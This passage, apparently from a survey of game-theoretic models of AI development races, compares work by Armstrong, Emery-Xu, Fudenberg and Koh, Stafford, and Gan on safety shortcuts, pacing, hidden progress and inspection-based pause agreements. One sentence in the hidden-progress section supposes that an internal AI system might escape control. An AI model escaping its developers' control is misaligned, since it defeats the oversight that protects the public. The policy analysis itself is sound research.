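More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. With e = 1 and µ = 2, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0% to 60% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, from 33% to 67% if each team knows only its own, and from 42% to 67% if every team knows all of them. The top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams alone, so a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities can take fewer precautions without losing its lead.

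When skill matters a great deal, private knowledge can reverse the effect, so that more teams mean less risk. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two. Only weak teams give up safety in that setting, and the best of five is unlikely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues still recommend encouraging teams to merge, because splitting them up would help only in unusual conditions and only if the new teams remained unaware of each other's capabilities.

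Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in the working paper *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result for companies using a different model. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which slows it down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to catastrophe when it arrives.

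They also find that above a critical number of firms, each firm races even though it expects achieving AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a firm suffers from a rival's catastrophe whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot produce this result, because no team in it can stay out of the race or receive a payoff below 0.

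The effect of extra resources on safety depends on the same critical number. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but according to UChicago Harris they can also make it safer when there are few firms, because a firm with more to spend can invest in both speed and safety. Limiting computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when only two or three developers compete. This is less clear for two states, since each may contain several firms that also compete with one another.

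### When the better team can lose

In the original model the highest score wins for certain. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Writing k for a state's score c − s, they give state 1 a chance of winning of

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m(k₁ − k₂))).

The number m is the *decisiveness* of the race, meaning how surely a better performance wins. When m is 0 the outcome is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the contest becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues studied. Enmity, not decisiveness, covers how much the winner gains.

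When two states know they are equally capable, cutting safety by ε raises a state's chance of winning by mε/4 and adds ε/2 to the risk of disaster. Each state therefore chooses a safety level of s = 2/(me), where e is the level of enmity, or full safety (s = 1) if the formula gives more than 1. At maximum enmity (e = 1), both are fully safe when m is 2, but their safety falls to 0.4 when m is 5 and towards zero as m rises further.

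If one state is ahead, the equations need a numerical solution. These are the risks at maximum enmity when both states know the gap.

| Known gap in capability | m = 2 | m = 5 | m unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 57% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 8% | 47% | 50% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 0% |

A decisive race is more dangerous when the two states are close. When luck counts for more, this pattern can reverse. At m = 2, equal states are perfectly careful, but a state that knows it is behind cuts corners and sometimes wins. Even at m = 5, a lead of 1 leaves a 17% risk, nearly all of it from races in which the trailing state cuts corners and wins by luck.

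Emery-Xu and colleagues agree with the earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues that enmity increases risk and that states are never worse off knowing nothing than knowing only their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues found openness safer than secrecy only when enmity was lower, but Emery-Xu and colleagues find that revealing both sides' capabilities can make the race safer even when enmity is high. With e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, it does so as long as m is below 6.

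The change comes from how narrowly the leader wins. When capabilities are public and the race is fully decisive, the leader gives up just enough safety to keep its score slightly above its rival's. Adding a little luck then makes its victory much less certain, so giving up safety helps less and both states become more careful. When capabilities are secret, the winner is usually well ahead, so the same amount of luck has little effect.

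Above the switching point, openness may do little harm at the values just given. By the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, the risk is about 49% under both secrecy and openness when decisiveness is unlimited. The difference is larger where skill matters more. If µ is 3, openness raises the risk from 13% to 27%.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with Cold War races. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted without proof of mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded with a hurried build-up. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Secrecy led the United States to take risks because it wrongly thought it was behind, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. In the space race, by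 contrast, openness caused the haste. The Soviet Union, a close rival, publicly demonstrated its progress by launching the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, and President Eisenhower responded by speeding up an American programme that he had allowed to lag.

These examples make the mechanism plausible but are weak evidence for it. They show haste and spending, which are easier to document than how much safety a government gave up. The Soviet boast was also a deception, whereas the states in the model never hold false beliefs about the range of capabilities. The atomic bomb is a closer match. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing key results. As the uncertainty shrank, the United States turned to secrecy and massive funding, and it carried out the first test even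 though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

### Does only the winner's safety matter?

The assumption that losers are harmless fits a race that ends when the first system is switched on, but it fits AI less well if both sides test and deploy dangerous systems along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax it by modeling overall safety as a weighted average of the two sides' safety levels, with weight γ on the winner's and 1 − γ on the loser's.

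Risk rises as the loser's safety counts for more. In one example, neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, e and µ are both 1, and luck plays no part. If only the winner's safety counts, each state chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If both states' safety counts equally, each chooses 0.25 and the risk is 75%. In the second case, caution slows a state just as much but reduces the risk by only half as much, so each state leaves more of the safety work to its rival.

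Using an average may still understate the risk. If either side's system could cause a disaster alone, both would have to be safe. In the same example, each state would again choose 0.5, but the chance that both systems were safe would be a quarter, so the risk would again be 75%. The original model's figures are therefore best read as low estimates for a race in which the loser keeps building.

The model also assumes that a disaster is equally bad for everyone, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the states differ in how much they mind disaster, the state that minds it more cuts its safety in response to its rival. They suppose that democracies mind disaster more than autocracies, by analogy with research on military casualties, but the result holds whichever government minds it more.

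### What this means for an agreement

Letting states choose any level of safety changes what an agreement has to prevent. The model of Roussel and colleagues is a version of this contest with only two safety levels, 1 and 0.85, and m = 1/σ. In their example, where the states are evenly matched, σ is 0.1 and the winner takes everything, trust decides the outcome for any L between 1.59 and 8.86. If the states can choose any level of safety, that range disappears and there is a single equilibrium, in which each state's safety is 0.2 × (1 + L) until it reaches 1 at L = 4.

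When L is 3, for example, neither state would gain by dropping from full safety to 0.85 while its rival stayed at full safety, but either would gain by dropping to 0.98. The rival would then have reason to cut safety too, and both would end up at 0.8. When L is above 4, a state that expects its rival to cut safety still does best by being slightly safer than that rival, so both move up to full safety without needing to trust each other. Whether it is more realistic to model two options or a continuous range depends on what the agreement covers. A ban on very large training runs leaves states with close to two options, while a promise to test thoroughly tempts them to make small cuts, which are also the hardest to detect.

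A binding promise by one side can still help. Suppose two equal states have an enmity of 1 and m is 5, so that each chooses a safety level of 0.4 and the risk is 60%. If one state commits to 0.6, the other does best to raise its own level to 0.51, because it no longer has to cut safety as much to stay ahead. The risk falls to 45%. The state that made the promise wins less often (39% of the time instead of 50%), but its payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.23 because its victories are safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same kind of response among firms, and Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this may be why some AI companies ask for regulation of the whole industry. The promise has to be binding because, once the rival had moved to 0.51, the first state would do better to lower its own level to about 0.46.

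Such a promise requires openness about safety practices, which is different from openness about capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues' "curse of too much information" is a reason to be careful about revealing how far each side has progressed. It is not a reason to prevent a rival from checking one's precautions, because states in all three of their settings choose their safety without seeing the rival's choice. If a race is decisive and enmity is high, disclosing progress calms rivals who turn out to be far apart and alarms those who turn out to be close, and they may not know which they are until they have disclosed it.

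States might therefore want to agree in advance on what each will do if the gap proves small. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models one such bargain, in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In their model, when being ahead is worth a great deal, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap falls within certain limits.

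The results above about secrecy and openness all come from contests in which each side decides once. Armstrong and colleagues describe their equilibrium as the end of a gradual process in which each team cuts its safety a little in response to the others. But if teams can observe and respond to one another, they can also meet restraint with restraint, which the model does not allow. Modeling decisions over time can also change how the gap between leader and laggard affects risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a laggard facing a moderately hostile leader waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford's work on contests over time finds that a wider gap increases risk when enmity is high and reduces it when enmity is low.

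Secrecy may also lose its value when firms can adjust their speed at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study this case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms see a rival's progress only after a delay.

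## Games over time: racing, pacing and waiting

A government that can see its rival's progress can slow down, then speed up again if the rival does not slow down too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 preprint by Fudenberg and Koh, analyses when such restraint lasts. It models two profit-maximising firms and suggests only in a footnote that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

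### A race against a moving safety line

Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability A is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that races for a year adds one unit. A safety threshold represents the state of safety research and institutions. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, that neither firm can change. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. While that firm is above it, both firms face a hazard of a disaster that permanently ends their profits, and the hazard depends only on how far above the threshold that firm is.

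Until a disaster happens, firm i earns profits at the rate exp(αA_i − βA_j), where j is its rival. Its own progress raises its profits at the rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. Both discount future profits at the rate r.

Suppose the hazard is a constant λ whenever capability is above the threshold, and take r = 0.10, α = 0.06, β = 0.02 and g = 0.5, numbers chosen only for illustration. Two equal firms that start on the threshold and pace for ever, moving at speed g, see their profits grow by 2% a year. For each unit of current profit, that future is worth

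C = 1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1/0.08 = 12.5.

If they race for ever, profits grow by 4% a year, but the hazard reduces their value in the same way as a higher discount rate:

R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.06 + λ).

Racing is worth 14.3 at a hazard of 0.01 and 11.1 at 0.03. Racing and pacing are worth the same when the hazard λ equals (1 − g)(α − β), which is 0.02 here.

This comparison shows what the two firms would choose jointly. Whether they will actually pace depends on what each could gain by acting alone. Fudenberg and Koh first look for *Markov perfect equilibria*, in which a firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the threshold, not on how the firms reached them. They study two pairs of strategies. In one, both firms race at all times. In the other, the pacing profile, equally capable firms move along the threshold together and a leader may wait for a follower.

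The pacing profile is an equilibrium when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β) = 0.02, which is also where the joint comparison reverses. Racing at all times is an equilibrium when λ is at most (1 − g)α = 0.03.

| Hazard per year | Both pace (C) | Both race (R) | Which is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12.5 | 14.3 | racing only |
| 0.025 | 12.5 | 11.8 | racing and pacing |
| 0.04 | 12.5 | 10.0 | pacing only |

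The cutoffs differ because the leader loses less by slowing down if its rival slows too. Moving from racing to pacing lowers the leader's profit growth by three percentage points a year. If the rival also slows, the leader regains one point because the rival's progress hurts it less. When the hazard is between 2% and 3% a year, the leader should therefore slow down only if its rival does too, which makes this a trust dilemma played over time.

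Fiercer rivalry widens the middle region. If β rises to 0.05, the lower cutoff falls to 0.005, because a joint race is worth less when each side gains mostly at the other's expense. Mutual pacing therefore becomes attractive at a much lower hazard, but the hazard needed for a leader to slow down alone stays at 0.03. Two states that see AI as nearly zero-sum might therefore share a strong interest in pacing and still race.

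At a hazard of 0.01, the firms race even though a disaster is 18% likely within 20 years and certain in the end. They do so because they discount the distant future and can lose only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. A government presumably would count them. If a disaster took away each side's future and also did it harm equal to what that future would have been worth under pacing, the hazard at which pacing becomes jointly better than racing would fall from 0.02 to 0.01.

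### Why a follower races and a leader may wait

In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind always races, because catching up raises its profits and adds nothing to the hazard. Slowing down would also make the leader less willing to wait.

The leader's decision depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. Suppose the hazard is 0.025 and the leader is on the threshold with a lead of one year's full-speed work. If the leader paces, the follower draws level in two years. If both then pace, the leader's future is worth 12.3 times its current profit, compared with 11.8 from racing. If the follower would keep racing after drawing level, pacing is worth only 11.7 to the leader, so it races from the start.

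The leader also has to be close enough to its rival and to the threshold. At the same hazard, it waits on the threshold only if its lead is less than about 4.2 years of full-speed work, because a longer wait would sacrifice too much growth. If capability has already outrun safety, the firms have to pause until safety catches up, while the systems they have already built remain dangerous. Two equal firms will accept a pause of up to about 1.4 years but will race on if safety needs longer, so restraint is easier to establish before a race has gone far.

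When the hazard is above 0.03, racing at all times stops being an equilibrium because a leader would rather slow down, even briefly, than keep racing. A firm that is level with its rival can exploit this by dropping slightly behind, because the rival then determines the hazard alone and has good reason to wait. The argument fails if the rival races regardless of the danger, because the firm that slows down then falls behind without lowering the hazard.

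For two states, the hardest part of this arrangement may be that the leader gives up its whole lead. In Stafford and Trager's bargain, the leader compensates the laggard by sharing discoveries, whereas here it lets the laggard catch up. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model value a lead only for the profit it brings, but a government that thought a lead essential to its security would be less willing to wait.

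The two sides must also agree on where the safety threshold is. In the model, both know it exactly. In practice, if one state honestly believed that safety research was further along than its rival did, the rival would think it was cheating even while it kept to the agreement.

### Threats and faster safety research

Firms might do better if their behaviour could depend on the past. For example, they could play GRIM, which threatens to race for ever after any departure from the agreed path. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat sustains permanent pacing if and only if pacing is worth at least as much as racing. With the payoffs above, the cutoff is again 0.02, so the threat does not widen the range in which firms can pace for ever.

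A firm on the threshold that starts racing gets at least R, whatever its rival does to punish it. It also gets no more than R, because the rival responds at once, before the firm can gain any of T, the value of a breakout. Patience therefore matters less here than in the repeated game. With a constant hazard, the cutoffs do not depend on the discount rate. If the hazard rises as capability moves further ahead of safety, patience helps, because the worst dangers of a race come late.

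At a hazard of 0.01, no credible threat would stop the race. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard is below the lower cutoff and firms discount the future enough, as they do with these numbers, two firms that start level on the threshold race forever in every *subgame-perfect* equilibrium. Such an equilibrium relies only on threats a firm would actually carry out.

Faster safety research favours pacing because it reduces the growth a firm gives up by pacing. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers one cutoff from 0.02 to 0.004 and the other from 0.03 to 0.006. With a constant hazard, always racing would stop being an equilibrium once g came close enough to 1.

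But a constant hazard implies that a small step over the threshold is as dangerous as a large one. If the hazard is instead κ times the distance above the threshold, faster safety research makes racing safer by keeping firms closer to the threshold, as well as reducing how much they must slow down to pace. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in this case the racing equilibrium can survive however close g comes to 1. With the numbers above, it survives whenever κ is below α(r − α + β), or 0.0036. The hazard then rises by less than 0.36 percentage points a year for each year of full-speed work by which capability exceeds safety. Good safety research would make such a race less deadly, but the firms would still need to trust each other to end it.

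### Hidden progress

AI companies often have more capable systems internally than the public can see. Fudenberg and Koh model this by supposing that a new capability stays hidden for a time L, then becomes public as the firm deploys it. A firm can therefore race for a time L before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but neither can go faster than full speed, so the firm that cheated keeps a permanent lead of L(1 − g). If g is 0.5, a one-year lag gives it a lead worth half a year's work.

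The lag makes a breakout valuable again. At a hazard of 0.025, T equals R at 11.8 when there is no lag, and rises towards 13.3 as the lag grows. Pacing remains an equilibrium until T reaches C, which is 12.5.

| Hazard per year | Longest lag at which pacing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| below 0.02 | pacing is never an equilibrium |
| 0.02 | no lag |
| 0.021 | 1.3 years |
| 0.025 | 8.4 years |
| 0.03 or more | any lag |

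These lags are long because the example uses slow rates of growth. If profits, risks and discounting all worked ten times as fast, the limits would be a tenth as long. They would be about seven weeks at the second-lowest hazard that allows pacing and ten months at the next. A lag matters most when mutual pacing is only slightly better than mutual racing.

The table shows only the conditions under which pacing is possible. When progress is hidden, racing by both firms is an equilibrium at every hazard and every lag, in the weaker sense that neither firm could gain by changing its whole plan at the start.

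The model also assumes that a hidden system brings neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. In reality, a developer could use the system to speed up its own research, which would make a breakout more attractive and shorten the longest lag at which pacing still holds. The system might also escape control or be stolen, and these risks would have the opposite effect if the developer took them into account.

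Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by admitting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests advanced AI systems. Revealing progress helps in their model because the other side can still respond to what it learns. In the one-off contests that Emery-Xu and colleagues study, revealing capabilities can raise or lower the risk.

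### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier preprint from July, studies firms that race until they stop and cannot start again. Fudenberg and Koh add in a footnote that the model may apply to states. The model has no advancing safety threshold, and the danger comes from developing the technology, not from having it, so the hazard ends once both firms have stopped. They then keep earning profits from what they have built.

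Suppose each firm sees at once when the other stops, with α, β and r as before. A firm whose rival has stopped for good can still raise its profits by 6% a year, so it continues if the hazard is below 0.06 and stops if it is higher. Above that level, a firm can safely stop first because its rival will see this and stop too, so both stop immediately in every equilibrium. If the hazard starts low and rises, the firms stop by the time it outweighs the gain from further development. Racing for ever is therefore not an equilibrium here, although it can be one in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* even with perfect observation.

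Slow detection brings it back. Racing for ever becomes an equilibrium, alongside stopping, when the rate at which news arrives falls below

rα / (λ − α + β).

At a hazard of 0.07, this is 0.2 per year, or an average delay of five years. With faster detection, firms may still run past the limit, because each wants the other to stop first. But a firm that holds out gains only the extra lead it builds before its rival notices, so once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

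Doubt about the rival is more damaging than delay. Suppose a firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever the danger. With the same hazard of 0.07, C is 10, R is 7.7 and S (stopping while the rival races for ever) is 5.3. If detection is immediate, stopping first is worthwhile when the chance that the rival is rational is at least

(R − S) / (C − S),

which is 51%. Below that, every equilibrium ends in disaster. The required chance falls to 31% if the hazard is 0.10, since racing is then worth less.

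Unlike the formula for the single game, this one doesn't include T, because a rational rival responds to a stop by stopping too. Katzke and Futerman are therefore right that the confidence a state needs falls as the gap between C and R widens, provided that one state can stop first and a rational rival will follow.

Faster detection can also make cooperation harder. Two firms might agree to stop on the same date, but each would be tempted to keep going until it knew the other had stopped. The sooner that news arrives, the less a firm risks by waiting for it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, each firm gives its rival only about an 8% chance of being rational. A simultaneous stop is possible if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium ends in disaster, and if it takes less than 0.56, stopping first becomes worthwhile.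 So little trust is enough for cooperation only because the hazard in this example is so high that racing for ever is worth very little.

A permanent stop is a strong assumption for states, since a government that closes a data centre can usually reopen it. Fudenberg and Koh expect that if firms could resume after stopping, the threat of resuming might support an earlier stop or might prolong the race.

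Stopping would not always remove the danger. If the technology already built remained just as hazardous forever, a firm would weigh the gain from further development only against the *increase* in the hazard. A uniformly higher hazard would then lengthen the race, because firms that already expect disaster have less to lose. A government convinced that catastrophe is likely whatever it does might reason the same way.

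### When waiting makes deployment safer

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an unpublished working paper, Stafford and colleagues model states that must decide when to deploy a risky technology. Each state's knowledge rises through three levels at random times. A state that waits can deploy the same capability more safely later, and at the top level it can deploy without risk. The first state to deploy successfully gains a decisive advantage, and the game ends. Each state's payoff is −1 if there is a disaster, −e if it loses (where e is the enmity between the states), and 0 if it wins.

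Consider two states that are level with each other but have not yet mastered the technology. If both wait until one can deploy safely, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected payoff is −e/2. Suppose one could deploy a modest version now, which would end the contest with probability f, including a probability d of disaster. Deploying would gain it fe/2 by reducing its chance of losing, at a cost of d. It therefore waits if

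d ≥ fe/2.

With f at one half, a state waits if the risk of disaster is at least 7.5% when enmity is 0.3, or 15% when enmity is 0.6. The same kind of condition must also hold for every other version it could deploy. The state waits because waiting gives it a safer chance of winning, and the condition doesn't depend on patience or punishment.

Waiting is less attractive to a state that is behind. When enmity is high and its technology gives it a real chance of winning, the lagging state deploys early instead of waiting to catch up. Helping it catch up can then reduce the overall danger, which is a reason for the leader to wait, as it does in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*.

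Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one example with enmity at 0.3, they vary the chance that deploying a state's most powerful version causes a disaster. Above about 20%, neither the leader nor the laggard deploys while one is ahead of the other. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still holds back. Below 17%, both deploy their most powerful version at every stage. Research that cuts the risk from just above 17% to just below it therefore makes an eventual disaster more likely. This is the most favourable case, because Stafford and colleagues report the equilibrium with the least risk when the model has several.

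The two models lead to different conclusions about safety research because it plays a different role in each. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises the speed at which firms can advance without danger, while in the model by Stafford and colleagues, it makes reckless deployment slightly less risky and therefore more tempting.

### If the first breach may win the race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a lead is never decisive, so the firm that falls behind can always punish a breach by racing in a later period. If a breach can win the race outright, the other firm may not get the chance to punish it.

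The repeated prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, C = 4 and R = 2 shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that a breach wins outright with probability p before the rival can respond, and that the winner then receives T in every later round. If the breach fails to win, both states race from then on. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when

δ(1 − p) ≥ (T − C) / (T − R),

where δ is the weight on the next round. The right-hand side is 1/3, the patience threshold when no breach is decisive. With δ at 0.9, punishment can deter a breach as long as its chance of winning is no more than 63%. A perfectly patient state could be deterred up to 67%.

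A decisive victory is probably worth more per round than a temporary breakout. If the winner received 10 per round instead of 5, the limits would fall to 24% and 25%. Greater patience hardly helps, because a patient state also values a permanent victory more. Punishment can therefore deter a breach that has some chance of winning the race, but not one that will probably win it when victory is worth a lot.

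When a breach is almost sure to be decisive, only the danger of the breach itself can still deter it. The states that Stafford and colleagues describe hold back for that reason, as do states in a trust dilemma. If that danger is not enough, an agreement has to reduce p by detecting a breakout while there is still time to stop it.

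## Agreements with inspections: what monitoring must achieve and who will pay for it

An inspector can deter cheating without catching every cheat. Suppose a rival finds a secret breakout in time to respond with probability p. The cheating state gets T if nobody finds the breakout and R, the value of a mutual race, if somebody does. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when

C ≥ (1 − p)T + pR,

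so p must be at least (T − C)/(T − R). The patience threshold for GRIM in the repeated game is the same fraction, so with T = 5, C = 4 and R = 2, one chance in three is again enough.

Sampling can bring the odds of discovery that high at little cost. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose AI chips with a tamper-resistant second processor that can prove what the chip has computed. They suggest that an international body test one finished device in a thousand. A batch of 1,000 doctored chips would then have a 63% chance of being discovered. By the same arithmetic, a batch of about 400 would have a one-in-three chance.

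The inspector, however, may be tempted not to inspect. If the other side always complies, inspections waste money, but if the inspector stops them, the other side gains by cheating. Rudolf Avenhaus, Morton Canty and other game theorists study such problems as inspection games. Gan (2026) writes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that their work covers guaranteed detection, the timing of inspections and deterrence. When both sides decide anew each time, the only equilibrium of the simplest inspection game is for both to act at random, with the inspector sometimes inspecting and the other side sometimes cheating. If an inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 0.1 and catching a breakout raises it by 2, the other side cheats 5% of the time. If the inspector instead commits in advance to inspecting slightly more than one time in three, the other side does not cheat. A treaty that fixes inspections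 in advance can therefore achieve more than an inspector who decides each time.

### Two limits on monitoring

In a single-author preprint, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, applies this reasoning to a pause in AI development. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the draft, and reports having checked all the output. The two main formulas are short enough to verify by hand, but the dates that follow from them also depend on a numerical simulation. The national payoffs are illustrative, not estimates of what any government wants.

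The model has a leader and a follower, with the same payoffs. Surviving is worth 1 to each, and full strategic control of AI is worth another 4, which they split equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. The four payoffs are therefore

- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
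- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both race.

The leader proposes a monitoring intensity m, the expected number of findings per month if one side cheats. If the follower refuses, both sides race. If it accepts, each side pays 27m in advance and then secretly chooses whether to pause or advance. If only one advances, inspectors may detect this within the response window w. If they do, the state that complied can restart its own programme, which gives both sides R, or keep waiting, which gives it S and the cheat T. It restarts, because R (1.0) is better than S (0.6). If inspectors find nothing in time, the breakout succeeds.

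Findings arrive at random, so the chance of none during the window is e^(−mw). Both sides have already paid for the monitoring, so its cost does not affect the decision to cheat. A state complies if

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R,

which sets a lower limit on monitoring:

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w.

The upper limit comes from what each state will pay. Cooperation has to be worth at least as much as a race after the bill for inspections, so

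m ≤ (C − R) / cost.

An agreement is possible only if, for both states, the rate of findings needed to deter cheating is no higher than the rate the state would pay for. With a window of 12 months, deterrence requires at least ln(2.2/1.5)/12, or 0.032 findings a month, and each state would pay for up to 1.5/27, or 0.056. At 0.032 findings a month, inspections reduce each state's payoff by 0.86 to 1.64, which is still more than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

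The inspections in this example are surprisingly weak. Inspectors would need 31 months on average to find a breakout, but they have only 12. Their chance of finding it in time is about 32%, which again equals (T − C)/(T − R), so a state that cheated would succeed about 68% of the time.

Few governments would be comfortable with those odds. Deterrence works only if the treaty's designers are right about the rival's payoffs. If the rival valued a breakout at more than about 3.9, rather than the assumed 3.2, no amount of monitoring that both sides would pay for could deter it, even on the first day. A government could insist on stopping most breakouts whatever the rival's motives, but holding the success rate to 10% would require 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either state would pay for. For the states to pay for that much monitoring, its price would have to fall from 27 to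 below 8.

Even when both sides have accepted enough monitoring at a price they will pay, Gan notes, mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

### Why time runs out

The response window depends on how quickly a cheat could gain a decisive position. For the follower, Gan defines this window as the time needed to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Gan fits the model to two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Catching up takes longer than the initial lag because the follower depends heavily at first on diffusion, meaning ideas that reach it from the leader, and diffusion fades as the gap closes. Diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share inferred from fitting the model rather than measured.

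During a pause, neither side's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. In the example, compute doubles every six months and research capacity every 12. A secret programme that starts later in the pause must make the same progress but has more chips to do it with, so the window shrinks even though an observer would see no change in the gap between the two sides' AI systems.

| Month of the pause | Follower's window (months) | Average time to a finding that deterrence requires (months) | Payoff after paying for inspections |
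|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both states would refuse to pay for inspections. The two limits on monitoring meet in month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months. After that, inspections could still deter a breakout but would cost more than the agreement is worth.

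Gan recalculates this date under other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which an agreement is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never possible |
| The compliant state needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| It needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
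| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader, and no diffusion | never possible |
| The leader would get 60% of control in a race, not half | 2.9 |

If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts past month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. After that point, a side that cheated could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart.

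Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer without making a breakout faster. In Gan's simulation, it cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by 32%. Gan applies the same reduction to the chosen risk of 10%, lowering it to 6.8%. C then rises from 2.5 to 2.6, so a breakout tempts each state less and both will pay more for inspections. The size of the effect is illustrative, since the 32% comes from a simulation and the 10% is invented.

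The results for closer rivals are the most discouraging, because the United States and China may be closer than in the example. A follower that relies on its own chips doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader. One that has equal compute but is six months behind catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the price would make an agreement possible, but by Gan's formula the agreement would last just under five months.

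Several assumptions matter as much as the numbers in the table. Gan counts a follower's breakout as successful once it passes the frozen leader, yet in the simulation a leader that waits out the full 36 months still reaches the final milestone first. The clock therefore applies when a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a state could use it to coerce its rival. Gan also assumes that the leader's window stays at 12 months. If that window shrinks too, and the leader's breakout is decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, the date moves to month 12.4.

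The dates are also not forecasts of how long a treaty would last, because Gan solves the game separately at each review date and keeps C at 2.5 throughout. Two governments that expected their agreement to fail in month 19 would presumably value it less in month 12, which could end it sooner. But an announced end would not cause the agreement to unravel the way cooperation does in a repeated game with a known last round, because cheating is punished within the same review period and the punishment does not depend on future rounds.

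### When the threat to restart is empty

The game's risks of 10%, 20% and 40% are much lower than those in the simulation that supplies the window. In that simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if one country develops at full speed, a figure Gan also takes from the AI Futures Project's worked example. The chance is 80% if two countries race and 2.3% if both pause for 36 months.

Adding the higher risks to the game at first destroys the case for an agreement, although they ought to strengthen it. A state that discovers a breakout can restart and regain half of the strategic control, but it keeps that half only if it survives the race. At 80% risk, its expected gain is 0.2 × 2, or 0.4, while restarting takes an extra 0.6 off its payoff before counting any added danger. The state would therefore rather fall behind than race, so S is now higher than R, as in chicken. Because the rival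 knows this, no amount of monitoring can deter it from breaking out.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the baseline cost of monitoring, the agreement is possible from then until month 10.4. During the first six months, something other than the threat to race would have to keep both powers in the agreement.

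If full-speed development carries a 25% risk, the threat to resume racing is credible from the first day, but a race is not dangerous enough for either state to pay much to avoid it. The agreement is possible only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. An agreement enforced by this threat therefore works only if governments fear a race enough to pay for inspections, but not so much that they would rather lose than resume it.

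The safety gains also depend on the assumption that the first country to reach the final milestone removes the danger from both programmes. If the follower carries on anyway, the chance of catastrophe with a two-year mutual pause is 79% instead of 7%.

### Plan A and its five-year pause

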